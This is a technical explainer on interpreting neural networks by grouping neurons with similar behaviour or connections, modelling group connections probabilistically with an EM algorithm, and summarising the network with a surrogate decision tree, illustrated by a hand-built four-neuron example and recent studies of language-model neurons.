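# Grouping a neural network's neurons by behaviour and explaining the network with a decision tree

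## The task and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples how to turn an input into an answer, such as a photograph into the name of a bird. It consists of many calculating units called neurons, and the reason for any answer is spread across them. One proposal for making a trained network understandable has three steps. The first groups neurons that behave alike. The second uses probabilities to describe how those groups connect to the rest of the network, or how strongly each neuron belongs to its group. The third turns the groups into a decision tree, a chart of short questions that a person can follow from top to bottom to reach an answer.

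The proposal belongs to interpretability research. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, defines an interpretability method as any process that describes an AI system's computations in terms a human can understand. The survey argues that such methods are useful in practice because a network can score well on a test set and still have learned a bad solution, since test sets typically miss some of what the network encounters in real use.

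### Neurons, weights and layers

A neuron in a neural network is a calculation. It takes in several numbers and multiplies each by a weight, a number that sets how much that input counts. It then adds up the products, adds another fixed number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation for those inputs.

Without the function at the end, a network of any size would reduce to a single weighted sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. In *NN2Rules*, Lal and Mithal (2022) trace its popularity to a 2011 finding that deeper networks train better with ReLU than with earlier S-shaped functions.

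Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the raw numbers, the output layer gives the answer, and any layers between them are hidden layers. This method needs only feedforward networks, in which each layer passes its activations to the next and nothing flows back. Training sets the weights and biases. An algorithm compares the network's answers with the correct ones, works out how each weight contributed to the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats. The explanation starts after training, when the weights are fixed.

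### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each of which is 0 or 1. It has one hidden layer with four neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(2x1 + 2x2 − 2)
- h3 = ReLU(x3)
- h4 = ReLU(2x3 − 1)

The output layer computes the score h1 + h2 + h3 + h4 − 0.5. The network predicts class 1 if the score is positive and class 0 otherwise. Its weights are hand-picked rather than trained so that, unlike with a real network, the right explanation is known in advance.

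For the input 1, 1, 0, h1 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and h2 is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. Since x3 is 0, h3 is 0 and h4 is ReLU(−1) = 0. The score is 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the network predicts class 1. The table lists all eight possible inputs.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
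| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |

Five inputs give class 1, and they are exactly the ones that fit the rule "(x1 and x2) or x3".

### Why group neurons at all

In every row, h2 is twice h1, and h3 equals h4. The four hidden neurons therefore carry only two pieces of information: whether x1 and x2 are both on, and whether x3 is on. Deleting h2 and h4, then counting h1 three times and h3 twice, would give the same score in all eight rows. Räuker and colleagues call a neuron redundant if it can be removed in this way, by rewriting the weights around it.

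Neurons in real networks also duplicate one another, though less exactly. *TreeView* (Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual reason, which is that a trained network spreads what it has learned over many neurons, so several of them can capture the same aspect of the data. Explaining the network one neuron at a time is then repetitive, and it can also mislead. In the example, switching off any one of the four hidden neurons changes no class in the table, so a hasty reader might conclude that none of them matters.

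Clustering means sorting items into groups by similarity, without defining the groups beforehand. Here the items are neurons, and the data on each neuron is its column of activations. The groups depend on which measure of similarity is chosen. The values in the columns for h1 and h2 rise and fall together but differ in size, so a measure based on the pattern groups the two neurons together, while one based on the raw values may separate them.

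Whether two neurons count as copies also depends on the inputs chosen. If x3 could be 0.5, h3 would be 0.5 and h4 would be 0, so they would no longer be copies. Räuker and colleagues describe this as a limit of every method that characterises neurons from a dataset, because the result depends on how varied the examples are.

Some researchers define a group by its connections instead. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) looks for sets of neurons with strong connections among themselves and weak connections to the rest of the network, which can be found without running the network on any input. In the example, both definitions give the same groups, because h1 and h2 draw only on x1 and x2, while h3 and h4 draw only on x3. The definitions can also give different groups. If x1 and x3 had the same value in every available example, a neuron connected to x1 and a neuron connected to x3 could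 behave identically without sharing any connection. From here on, a group is a set of neurons that behave alike, unless the text says otherwise.

Grouping neurons by behaviour assumes that each neuron responds to one kind of thing. Many neurons in real networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so no single group fits them.

### What each step takes in and gives out

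Grouping starts with the trained network and a collection of inputs. Running the network on each input and recording every hidden activation produces a table like the one above, but much larger. A clustering algorithm compares the neurons' columns and returns a list of groups. In the example, the sensible result is two groups, {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}.

The probability step uses the groups and the network's weights mainly to estimate connection probabilities. Each is the probability that a neuron in a given group has a strong connection to a given neuron in an adjacent layer. In the example these are all 0 or 1, since x1 connects to both members of {h1, h2} and to neither member of {h3, h4}. In a trained network they fall in between, and a group whose values are near 0 or 1 has a clearer role than one whose values are near a half. Some versions of the step estimate the probability that a neuron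 belongs to a group.

To build the tree, one first labels each group with its state on a given input. A group has a few typical states. In the example, {h1, h2} is either silent, with both activations at zero, or active. The meta-feature of an input is the list of its labels, one per group, so the input 1, 1, 0 has the meta-feature "active, silent". A tree-building algorithm takes the meta-features and the network's answers and fits a decision tree, called a surrogate tree, to reproduce those answers. The tree doesn't use the connection probabilities, so one can build it without computing them, but then one loses the account of how the groups connect to the rest of the network.

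### Why a tree

A decision tree starts with one question. The answer selects a branch, which leads either to another question or to a leaf, where the tree gives its class. One possible tree for the example network begins with "is x3 on?" and gives class 1 if it is. If x3 is off, the next question is whether x1 is on, and if so, whether x2 is. At each point in the tree, the algorithm that builds it looks for the question that best separates the classes.

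Decision trees are appealing because every answer comes with its own short path of questions. AIhub's *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020) contrasts this with saliency maps, heat maps that mark the parts of an image that counted most towards an answer. In its example, an image classifier labels one bird photograph Eared Grebe and another Horned Grebe, and one of the labels is wrong. Both maps highlight the bird and look nearly identical, so they don't help explain the mistake. A path through a tree would at least show which question separated the two photographs.

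In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) say that a neural network's decisions are hard to explain because the network stores what it learns in layered representations spread over many neurons. They argue that explaining a particular decision would be much easier if the same knowledge were expressed as a hierarchy of decisions.

A ReLU network can be converted exactly into a decision tree. Each hidden neuron outputs either zero or a positive number, so it can serve as a yes-or-no test. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (2024) uses this to build a tree that computes the same function as the network, with hidden neurons as the branching points and the output layer's arithmetic in each leaf. For a single hidden layer of d neurons, the tree has 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes. Four neurons give a manageable 31 nodes, but twenty give more than two million,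 which is a good reason to group neurons first.

Much of that tree is unnecessary when neurons duplicate each other. The example's exact tree has 16 leaves, one for each on-off pattern of the four neurons, but h1 and h2 switch on together and so do h3 and h4, so the eight inputs reach only four of those leaves. A tree that branches on two groups with two states each needs at most seven nodes. However, it loses the exact tree's guarantee of matching the network by construction. It matches only as far as the members of each group behave alike, and someone has to check that they do.

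Work on hybrid models gives some reason to think that a few neurons may be enough. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán built image classifiers in which the layers of a neural network feed a tree whose questions each use only a few features. They found that relatively small subsets of neurons were entirely responsible for sorting images into particular classes. Their tree is part of the classifier, though, so it avoids the harder task of imitating a separate network.

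### Where the idea comes from

Rule extraction is the older name for turning a trained network into something readable. It aims to derive a set of rules from the network, such as "if x1 is on and x2 is off, then class 1". El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, count 81 distinct methods and date the first to 1988. They describe a burst of papers in the 1990s, a decline, and a recent revival as interest in interpretability returned.

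Researchers in the field still classify methods by a scheme that *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) credits to Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, who published it in 1995. Its best-known distinction is based on how much information a method uses from inside the network.

A decompositional method finds a rule for each hidden and output neuron, then combines the rules until only inputs and answers remain. Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). They work out which combinations put each of two hidden ReLU neurons above zero, substitute the results into the output neuron, and arrive at the rule that a tomato is ripe if it is red and either medium or big. The same procedure works on the network above. The sum x1 + x2 − 1 is positive only when both inputs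 are 1, so h1 and h2 each stand for "x1 and x2", while h3 and h4 each stand for "x3". Any one of the four neurons is enough to lift the score above zero, so the output neuron joins their rules with "or".

Lal and Mithal state that their extracted rules match the network on every input. The drawback of such methods is how much searching they require. El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that a neuron with n on-off inputs has up to 2^n combinations to examine. Many methods therefore limit the length of the rules or simplify the network first.

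A pedagogical method feeds inputs to the network, records the outputs, and fits rules or a tree to the pairs. It doesn't use the network's internals, so it works for any kind of model. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) traces the approach to Craven and Shavlik in 1994, who framed it as learning the function the network computes. TREPAN, one of the best-known examples, grows a decision tree by querying the network for more data wherever it needs to choose a question. On the example network, it would take eight queries to recover the rule. With thirty on-off inputs there are over a billion combinations, so the method has to sample them, and the tree may be wrong on combinations it didn't sample.

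Lal and Mithal judge that decompositional methods match the network more closely and that pedagogical ones are easier to understand. The three-step proposal is meant to offer some of each advantage. It uses the network's internals to find the groups, then fits a tree to the network's answers as a pedagogical method would. Such mixed methods are called eclectic, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify *TreeView* as one.

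A limited search found no earlier work than *TreeView* in which groups of neurons feed a decision tree. *TreeView* does not include the probability model, which comes from a separate line of research. The search found no published system that joins all three steps and did not identify a paper that first proposed combining them. Results therefore exist only for the method's separate parts.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

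Fidelity and faithfulness are different qualities of an explanation. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate tree and the network give the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Faithfulness is how well the explanation describes the computation that produces the network's answer.

On the example network, the tree that begins with x3 and a tree that begins with x1 and tests x3 last both have a fidelity of 100 per cent. The network itself evaluates all four hidden neurons, in no particular order, and adds up their outputs. Neither tree shows that the network does every computation twice.

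## Grouping neurons that respond alike

To compare neurons by their recorded activations, a researcher represents each neuron's behaviour as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A distance assigns a number to each pair of vectors, small if they are alike and large if they are not, and a clustering algorithm groups neurons that are small distances apart. The researcher chooses the inputs, the vector, the distance and the number of groups, and changing any of these can change the groups even if the network stays the same.

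### Raw activations and the problem of scale

The simplest vector is the neuron's column of activations, one number per input. Over the eight inputs of the example network, h1 is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1) and h2 is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2). The usual distance between two vectors is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of their squared differences. Since h1 and h2 differ by 1 on two inputs, their distance is √2, or about 1.41. The distance from h1 to h3 is 2, and the distance from h3 to h4 is 0. A clustering algorithm set to find two groups returns the sensible ones, {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}.

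Multiplying the weights and bias of h2 by ten, so that h2 = ReLU(20x1 + 20x2 − 20), and cutting its weight in the output layer from 1 to 0.1 leaves every score in the table unchanged. But h2 is now 20 on two inputs where h1 is 1, and the distance between them rises from 1.41 to 26.9. h1 is now much closer to h3 than to h2, and the two groups become {h1, h3, h4} and {h2}. Any hidden ReLU neuron can be rescaled this way, because multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. A network's outputs therefore don't fix the scale of its hidden neurons, so a grouping that depends on scale depends partly on which scale training happened to produce.

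Pearson's correlation removes the scale. For two columns a and b it is

r(a, b) = mean[(a − mean a)(b − mean b)] / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of b),

and it runs from −1, when one falls exactly as the other rises, to 1, when they rise and fall in step. Over all eight inputs the correlation is 1 between h1 and h2, 1 between h3 and h4, and 0 between the pairs. Multiplying h2 by ten changes none of these values.

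Standardising each column first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, has the same effect. Over n inputs, the squared Euclidean distance between two standardised columns is 2n(1 − r), where r is their correlation, so perfectly correlated neurons are at distance 0. A neuron with the same activation on every input has a standard deviation of zero, so its correlation with other neurons is undefined and it has to be left out or handled separately.

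Cosine similarity, another common measure, multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. It also ignores scale, but it doesn't subtract the means, so it can differ considerably from correlation. For example, h1 and h3 have a correlation of 0 but a cosine similarity of 0.35, because both columns contain only zeros and positive numbers and both are positive on the input 1, 1, 1.

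Neurons can also be grouped without measuring the distance between them. Mihelčić, Grubišić and Keber (2025), in *A redescription mining framework for post-hoc explaining and relating deep learning models*, search for conditions on the range of neurons' activations that hold for the same inputs. They score a match by the Jaccard index, the number of inputs that satisfy both conditions divided by the number that satisfy at least one. In the example, "h1 is above 0" and "h2 is above 0" hold for the same two inputs, so the index is 1. For h1 and h3, the index is 1/5.

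Their example comes from a network that grades dementia. The patients for whom three neurons' activations fall within certain ranges are nearly the same patients whose cognitive tests and biological measurements fall within certain ranges. Twelve patients satisfy both sets of conditions and sixteen satisfy at least one, so the index is 0.75. The result is easy to read because it is already a rule, but it covers only twelve patients. The later steps of the method also need all the neurons sorted into groups, which a list of such rules doesn't do.

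### Describing a neuron by its inputs and outputs

Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, replaces the column of activations with a list of correlations. For a network with M inputs and N outputs, the vector of hidden neuron k is

v_k = (r(x_1, h_k), …, r(x_M, h_k), r(h_k, y_1), …, r(h_k, y_N)),

where x stands for the inputs, y for the outputs, and each r is Pearson's correlation over the data set. Earlier methods in the same line of research measured only how strongly a neuron was related to each input and output. The correlations also have a sign, so they show whether the neuron's activation rises or falls with a given input.

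With the score as the output, the example network has these vectors over all eight inputs:

| Neurons | x1 | x2 | x3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.79 |
| h3 and h4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.61 |

The vectors are easier to read than the activations. The first row describes neurons that become more active as x1 and x2 increase and do not respond to x3. The vectors' length depends on the number of inputs and outputs, not on the number of examples. Like the correlation, the vectors are unaffected by scale.

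However, the summary loses information because correlation picks up only linear relationships. For example, one neuron in a deeper layer might be on when exactly one of x1 and x2 is on, and another when exactly one of x2 and x3 is on. Over all eight inputs, neither neuron correlates with any single input, and the two don't correlate with each other. If both affect the output equally, their vectors can be identical, and this method would then group them together, while grouping by raw correlation would keep them apart.

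Watanabe calls the entries "effects", which is too strong, because a neuron can correlate with an output without affecting it. If the output layer of the example network counted h3 twice and h4 not at all, all eight scores would stay the same, and h4 would still correlate with the score at 0.61 despite contributing nothing to it. Similarly, in the input half of the vector, a neuron can correlate with a pixel it has no connection to, because neighbouring pixels in an image tend to be similar.

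### Opposite signs

Two neurons can also respond in exactly opposite ways. If the example network had a fifth neuron, h5 = ReLU(1 − x3), it would be on whenever h3 was off, and its vector would be the negative of h3's. The two vectors would therefore be far apart. Watanabe argues that v and −v describe the same role, since either neuron gives the same information about the input, so the signs need to be aligned before clustering.

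The alignment algorithm picks a neuron at random and adds up the cosine similarities between its vector and every other neuron's. If the sum is negative, it reverses the sign of the whole vector. Each reversal turns a negative sum into a positive one of the same size, which raises the total similarity over all pairs. Watanabe ran 5,000 rounds in each experiment and found that the vectors were closer together afterwards.

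Grouping neurons that respond in opposite ways is reasonable for a decision tree. If h3 is on exactly when h5 is off, testing either neuron splits the inputs the same way. But the group is harder to label. Some members switch on when others switch off, so "active" doesn't describe the whole group.

### Ward's method and the merge tree

Watanabe then clusters the vectors with a method that Ward published in 1963. Every neuron starts as a group of its own. At each step the algorithm joins the two groups whose union adds least to the total spread, which is the sum of the squared distances from each vector to the average of its group. For groups A and B, the increase is

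cost(A, B) = (|A| × |B|) / (|A| + |B|) × ‖average of A − average of B‖²,

where |A| is the number of neurons in A and the double bars stand for Euclidean length. The first factor makes it expensive to join large groups. If the averages are at distance 1, joining two single neurons costs 0.5, while joining two groups of ten costs 5.

In the example, the algorithm joins h1 with h2 and h3 with h4, and neither merge increases the total squared distance between the neurons and their group averages. The last merge would increase it by 1.70, because the squared distance between the two groups' averages is 1.70 and the first factor is 2 × 2 / 4 = 1. The jump from 0 to 1.70 is a good reason to stop at two groups.

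The record of merges is called the merge tree. It has single neurons at one end and one group containing all of them at the other, and cutting it at any level gives a set of groups that includes every neuron. Unlike a decision tree, it makes no predictions. Because groups are merged but never split, each coarse group consists of whole finer groups, so a reader can start with a few coarse groups and look at the finer groups inside the interesting ones. A group's average vector is used to describe its role.

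### Digits and vegetable prices

Watanabe first tried the method on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The images were 14 by 14 pixels and the network had one output per digit, so each hidden neuron had a vector of 206 correlations. Training used 500 images per digit. Watanabe plotted the merge tree at 4, 8 and 16 groups.

Some of the four coarse groups are easy to interpret. One correlates with dark pixels in the shape of a 6 and light pixels in the shape of a 7, and correlates positively with the output for 6 and negatively with the output for 7. Another responds to a region shaped like a 0 and correlates most with the output for 0. Other groups are harder to interpret. One group at the middle level responds to an area shaped like a 9 but correlates mainly with the output for 2. Splitting that group in two at the finest level adds very little, because one half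 behaves almost the same as the whole group and the other has no correlation above 0.2 in absolute value with any output.

The second network predicted next month's consumer price indices for taro, radish and carrot from 36 months of past data, after training on 270 samples. Watanabe plotted 3, 6 and 12 groups. The three coarse groups correlate with the outputs in the same order, weakest for radish and strongest for carrot, and anyone looking only at outputs might take them for copies. Their inputs differ:

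- The first group follows the seasons, with high correlations for prices one month, one year, two years and three years earlier.
- The second draws almost equally on all months, apart from recent radish prices.
- The third relates most to prices 8, 20 and 32 months earlier, though its correlations stay below 0.3.

This is the better argument for the method, because the input correlations show a division of labour that the output correlations don't. But both experiments depend on Watanabe's interpretation of the plots. Watanabe didn't switch off a group to test whether the network's answers changed as the group's description suggests.

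### How many groups to keep

A merge tree leaves open how many groups to keep. Watanabe acknowledges that there is no way to determine which criterion gives the best clustering of a trained network, because nobody can express interpretability as a formula. He concludes that such methods therefore can't be compared numerically, and leaves a statistical test of the groups to future work. Choosing the number of groups is harder for larger networks, since a merge tree for thousands of neurons can be cut in thousands of places.

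Lan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community*, use a score to choose the number of groups. They group neurons by their pattern of connections, but this way of choosing would also work for groups found by behaviour. They try every number from 1 to 20 and keep the one with the highest score. The score is higher when the members of a group react similarly to changes in the input and behave consistently, and it also depends on how the groups connect. For an MNIST network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons, the best numbers were 14, 15 and 10.

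*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) clusters features that a second network learns from a language model's activations, rather than the model's own neurons. To compare different numbers of groups, it uses the gap statistic, which measures how much tighter the groups are than they would be in data without structure. It also uses a language model's ratings of how well a written description fits each group, and a penalty for groups whose descriptions repeat each other.

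Neither score avoids Watanabe's objection. Lan and colleagues have to set the weights that balance the parts of their score, and *NeuroCogMap* depends on a language model's criteria for a good description. A score does make the choice repeatable and shows readers what the researchers were aiming for. The three-step method also has a practical limit on the number of groups, because each group adds a label to the meta-feature and a possible question to the decision tree.

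### The data decide what counts as alike

Suppose the only available inputs for the example network are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). On these, h1, h3 and h4 all have the column (0, 0, 0, 1), and h2 has (0, 0, 0, 2). Every pair correlates perfectly, so all four neurons fall into one group. Watanabe's vectors are also identical for all four, because columns that are positive multiples of each other have the same correlations with everything else.

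The data causes this problem, because x3 is on in these four inputs exactly when x1 and x2 are both on. A different distance measure or clustering algorithm won't help. Adding one input, (0, 0, 1), splits the neurons again, because it switches on h3 and h4 but not h1 and h2.

Real data contain many such coincidences, and usually nobody knows in advance what they are. Repeating the grouping on a different sample and checking which groups reappear guards against accidents of sampling. It doesn't guard against a coincidence present in every sample, such as two objects that always appear together in the photographs. Separating the two requires inputs chosen or constructed to contain one without the other.

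### Neurons in language models

Recent work applies the same ideas to transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the models discussed here predict the next token. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block with neurons much like those in the example. Researchers often group components that co-activate, meaning that they are active on the same text.

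The choice of similarity measure matters as much in language models as in small networks. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) studied neurons in the last feedforward block of Pythia and GPT-2 models that strongly influence the prediction of rare tokens. They clustered these neurons by Ward's method, using the distance 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between two neurons. Taking the absolute value serves the same purpose as Watanabe's sign alignment, because it puts neurons that are exact opposites at distance 0.

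Liu and colleagues conclude that these neurons form a coordinated group, and they report an average cosine similarity of about 0.41 within it, against 0.03 for random neurons. The correlations are far weaker, averaging between 0.004 and 0.052 within groups of 50 rare-token neurons across five models. In GPT-2 Large, the average is no higher than among random neurons. A correlation of 0.05 means a distance of 0.95, well above the 0.5 at which they cut the merge tree. An average can hide some strongly correlated pairs, and positive and negative values cancel. Still, the evidence for coordination looks much stronger with cosine similarity than with correlation. One possible reason is that cosine similarity can be well above zero for neurons that don't rise and fall together if their average activations are far from zero, as with h1 and h3, whose similarity was 0.35.

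Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They standardised each neuron's activation so that differences in scale wouldn't determine the groups. Their algorithm sorts neurons and texts into groups at the same time, to find sets of neurons that are highly active on a particular set of texts. It moves one neuron or text at a time to the group that maximises the average activation within groups multiplied by a score for balanced group sizes. Without the balance score, the algorithm could produce one huge group and many tiny ones.

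To compare methods, they averaged the activation of each group on a text and trained a simple classifier to tell from those averages what category the text belonged to, such as mathematics or translation. For the largest model, the classifier's accuracy on new texts was as follows:

| Number of groups | k-means | Ward's method | Spectral clustering | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51.2% | 52.5% | 35.4% | 60.0% |
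| 10 | 70.7% | 73.0% | 61.4% | 75.4% |
| 15 | 79.1% | 76.5% | 71.3% | 82.4% |
| 20 | 79.3% | 78.9% | 77.3% | 81.8% |

K-means assigns each neuron to the nearest of a fixed number of group averages, and spectral clustering splits a graph of similarities. The new algorithm scores best throughout, but with 20 groups the older methods come within a few points of it. The more computationally demanding methods were also at a disadvantage, because Yu and colleagues first reduced the neurons to 10,000 small clusters for them. It is encouraging for the three-step method that a handful of group averages carries so much information about the input. The classifier can't show whether the language model itself relies on the groups.

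Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, points out that being active together is weak evidence of a shared function. Components may respond to the same thing earlier in the network while adding little to the answer. Xu clustered attention heads by whether they focused sharply on the same inputs, then ablated the clusters. Ablation means replacing part of a network's activity, here with zeros, to see what changes. Xu compared the damage with that from removing random sets of heads of the same size.

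In two ordinary models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, the chosen groups passed on both artificial and natural text. Removing five heads from OLMo's first layer raised the prediction error on the artificial text by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random sets. In OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only some of its parts, the clustering found a pattern well beyond chance, but removing the group made the predictions slightly better. The successes count for somewhat less because Xu used existing labels of what the heads do to choose the number of groups and the group to test. The failure is more informative, because even with those labels, the method didn't find a group whose removal made the predictions worse.

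Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, grouping neurons in Llama-3.1-8B using ten million pieces of text. The 30 layers they searched contain about 430,000 neurons, which makes more than 90 billion pairs. For each text, they picked the five most important neurons in each layer, then counted how often two neurons were picked for the same text. They linked pairs that were picked together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then split the resulting graph into groups.

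Their measure of a neuron's importance is the size of its activation multiplied by a gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the log-probability of the model's most likely next token changes as the activation changes. The product estimates how much the neuron contributes to the prediction, whereas the activation alone shows only how strongly the neuron responds.

A group counted as explaining a prediction if removing the group changed the prediction substantially and removing nearly all the other feedforward neurons in the same layers preserved it. On new texts, groups of up to 128 neurons met both conditions in at least one layer for 10.3 per cent of predictions. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing any one of the six makes almost no difference, as in the example network, but removing all of them changes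 the probability of the model's top prediction by 0.42 on average.

Shilov and colleagues then repeated the procedure on a million texts with other measures of importance. Activation times gradient explained 9.94 per cent of predictions, and the gradient alone explained 6.31 per cent. Three measures based on activation alone explained between 2.53 and 2.74 per cent. Shuffling neurons between the groups found with the main measure gave a slightly better result, 2.91 per cent. The scale of the activations can't be the main reason for the low figures, because one of the three measures used standardised activations.

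This result shows that groups of strongly active neurons can be no better than shuffled groups at accounting for a network's answers. It doesn't show that Watanabe's vectors would fail, because it comes from one model and a demanding test, and a list of the five most active neurons is much cruder than a correlation over a whole data set.

The number of groups was still a problem at this scale. With any single setting of the parameter that controls how finely the graph splits, the groups explained at most 5.74 per cent of predictions. Shilov and colleagues reached 10.3 per cent by pooling the groups from six settings, so the same neuron can appear in several groups. They also found that the groups were sensitive to the texts used to build the graph.

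Multiplying by the gradient would be easy in a small network. In the example, the gradient of the score with respect to a hidden neuron is the neuron's output weight. When h2 is ten times larger and its output weight ten times smaller, the product is unchanged, so the distance from h1 to h2 goes back to 1.41. If h4's output weight is zero, h4's column becomes all zeros, and it no longer looks like a copy of h3.

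## Estimating groups from connection probabilities

Grouping neurons by their weights doesn't depend on the inputs given to the trained network. Watanabe and two colleagues worked on this approach before Watanabe turned to correlation vectors. Their model supplies the connection probabilities in the method's second step, and it can also group neurons by itself.

In this section, a group is a set of neurons in one layer that connect to mostly the same neurons in the layers before and after. Neurons in the same layer of a feedforward network don't connect to each other, so the many grouping methods that look for dense connections inside a group can't find these groups. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) therefore adapted a method that groups the members of any network by what they connect to, from *Mixture models and exploratory analysis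 in networks* (Newman and Leicht, 2007). *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018) revised the adapted model, and this section describes the revised version.

### From weights to a probability model

The method first reduces each weight to one of three cases, using a threshold ξ. A weight of ξ or more is a positive connection, a weight of −ξ or less is a negative connection, and anything in between counts as no connection. For a neuron k in the layer of interest, a neuron i in the layer before and a neuron j in the layer after:

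- A⁺(i, k) is 1 if the connection from i to k is positive, and 0 otherwise.
- A⁻(i, k) is 1 if that connection is negative, and 0 otherwise.
- B⁺(k, j) and B⁻(k, j) record the connection from k to j in the same way.

The model treats these records as the outcome of chance. Each neuron belongs to one group, and the group sets the probability of each connection:

- π(c) is the probability that a neuron belongs to group c. These values add up to 1 over all groups.
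- τ⁺(c, i) and τ⁻(c, i) are the probabilities that a neuron in group c has a positive or a negative connection from neuron i.
- τ′⁺(c, j) and τ′⁻(c, j) are the same probabilities for a connection to neuron j.

The τ values are the connection probabilities. To write the likelihood compactly, let f(a, t) = tᵃ(1 − t)¹⁻ᵃ, which equals t if the record a is 1 and 1 − t if it is 0. The probability that neuron k belongs to group c and has exactly the connections it has is then

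P(k, c) = π(c) × ∏ᵢ f(A⁺(i, k), τ⁺(c, i)) f(A⁻(i, k), τ⁻(c, i)) × ∏ⱼ f(B⁺(k, j), τ′⁺(c, j)) f(B⁻(k, j), τ′⁻(c, j)),

where ∏ means multiplying over all neurons i or j. If g(k) is the group of neuron k, the likelihood of all the connections and groups together is the product of P(k, g(k)) over every neuron k in the layer.

Multiplying the factors is valid only if a neuron's connections are independent of each other given its group. The model also treats "positive" and "negative" as separate events, although no weight can be both.

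### The two updates

The groups are unknown in advance, so the model gives each neuron a membership q(k, c), the probability that neuron k belongs to group c given its connections. The memberships and the connection probabilities depend on each other, so the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between updating each.

From the current memberships, the algorithm re-estimates the group sizes and connection probabilities:

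π(c) = Σₖ q(k, c) / K

τ⁺(c, i) = Σₖ q(k, c) A⁺(i, k) / Σₖ q(k, c)

K is the number of neurons in the layer, and Σₖ sums over them. The other three kinds of τ use the same formula with their own records. Each τ is the share of the group's members that have the connection, with each neuron weighted by its membership in the group.

From these values, the algorithm updates the memberships:

q(k, c) = P(k, c) / Σₛ P(k, s),

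where s runs over all the groups. Watanabe and colleagues derive both updates by maximising the expected logarithm of the likelihood, Σₖ Σ_c q(k, c) ln P(k, c). They run 200 rounds and then put each neuron in the group where its membership is highest.

### One round on the example

With a threshold of 0.5, every non-zero weight in the example network is a positive connection. Neurons h1 and h2 connect to x1 and x2, and h3 and h4 connect to x3. All four connect to the output.

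Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and the starting guess gives h1 and h2 a membership of 0.6 in A and h3 and h4 a membership of 0.4 in A. The memberships in A add up to 2, so π(A) = 2/4 = 0.5. The connection probability to group A is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6 from x1, also 0.6 from x2, and (0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4 from x3. The corresponding probabilities for group B are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6.

For h1, which connects to x1 and x2 but not to x3,

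P(h1, A) = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.108

P(h1, B) = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.032.

The output connection makes no difference, because every neuron has it. The new membership of h1 in A is 0.108 / (0.108 + 0.032) = 0.77. The result for h2 is the same, and by the same arithmetic h3 and h4 fall to 0.23. Further rounds quickly settle the matter:

| Round | A's connection probabilities to x1, x2, x3 | h1 and h2 in A | h3 and h4 in A |
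|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.77, 0.77, 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.97, 0.97, 0.03 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |

The connection probabilities approach 1, 1, 0 for A and 0, 0, 1 for B.

Someone who has already grouped the neurons by their activations needs only the formula for τ. Every membership is then 0 or 1, and a connection probability is the share of the group's members that have the connection. The model can therefore describe groups found by another method.

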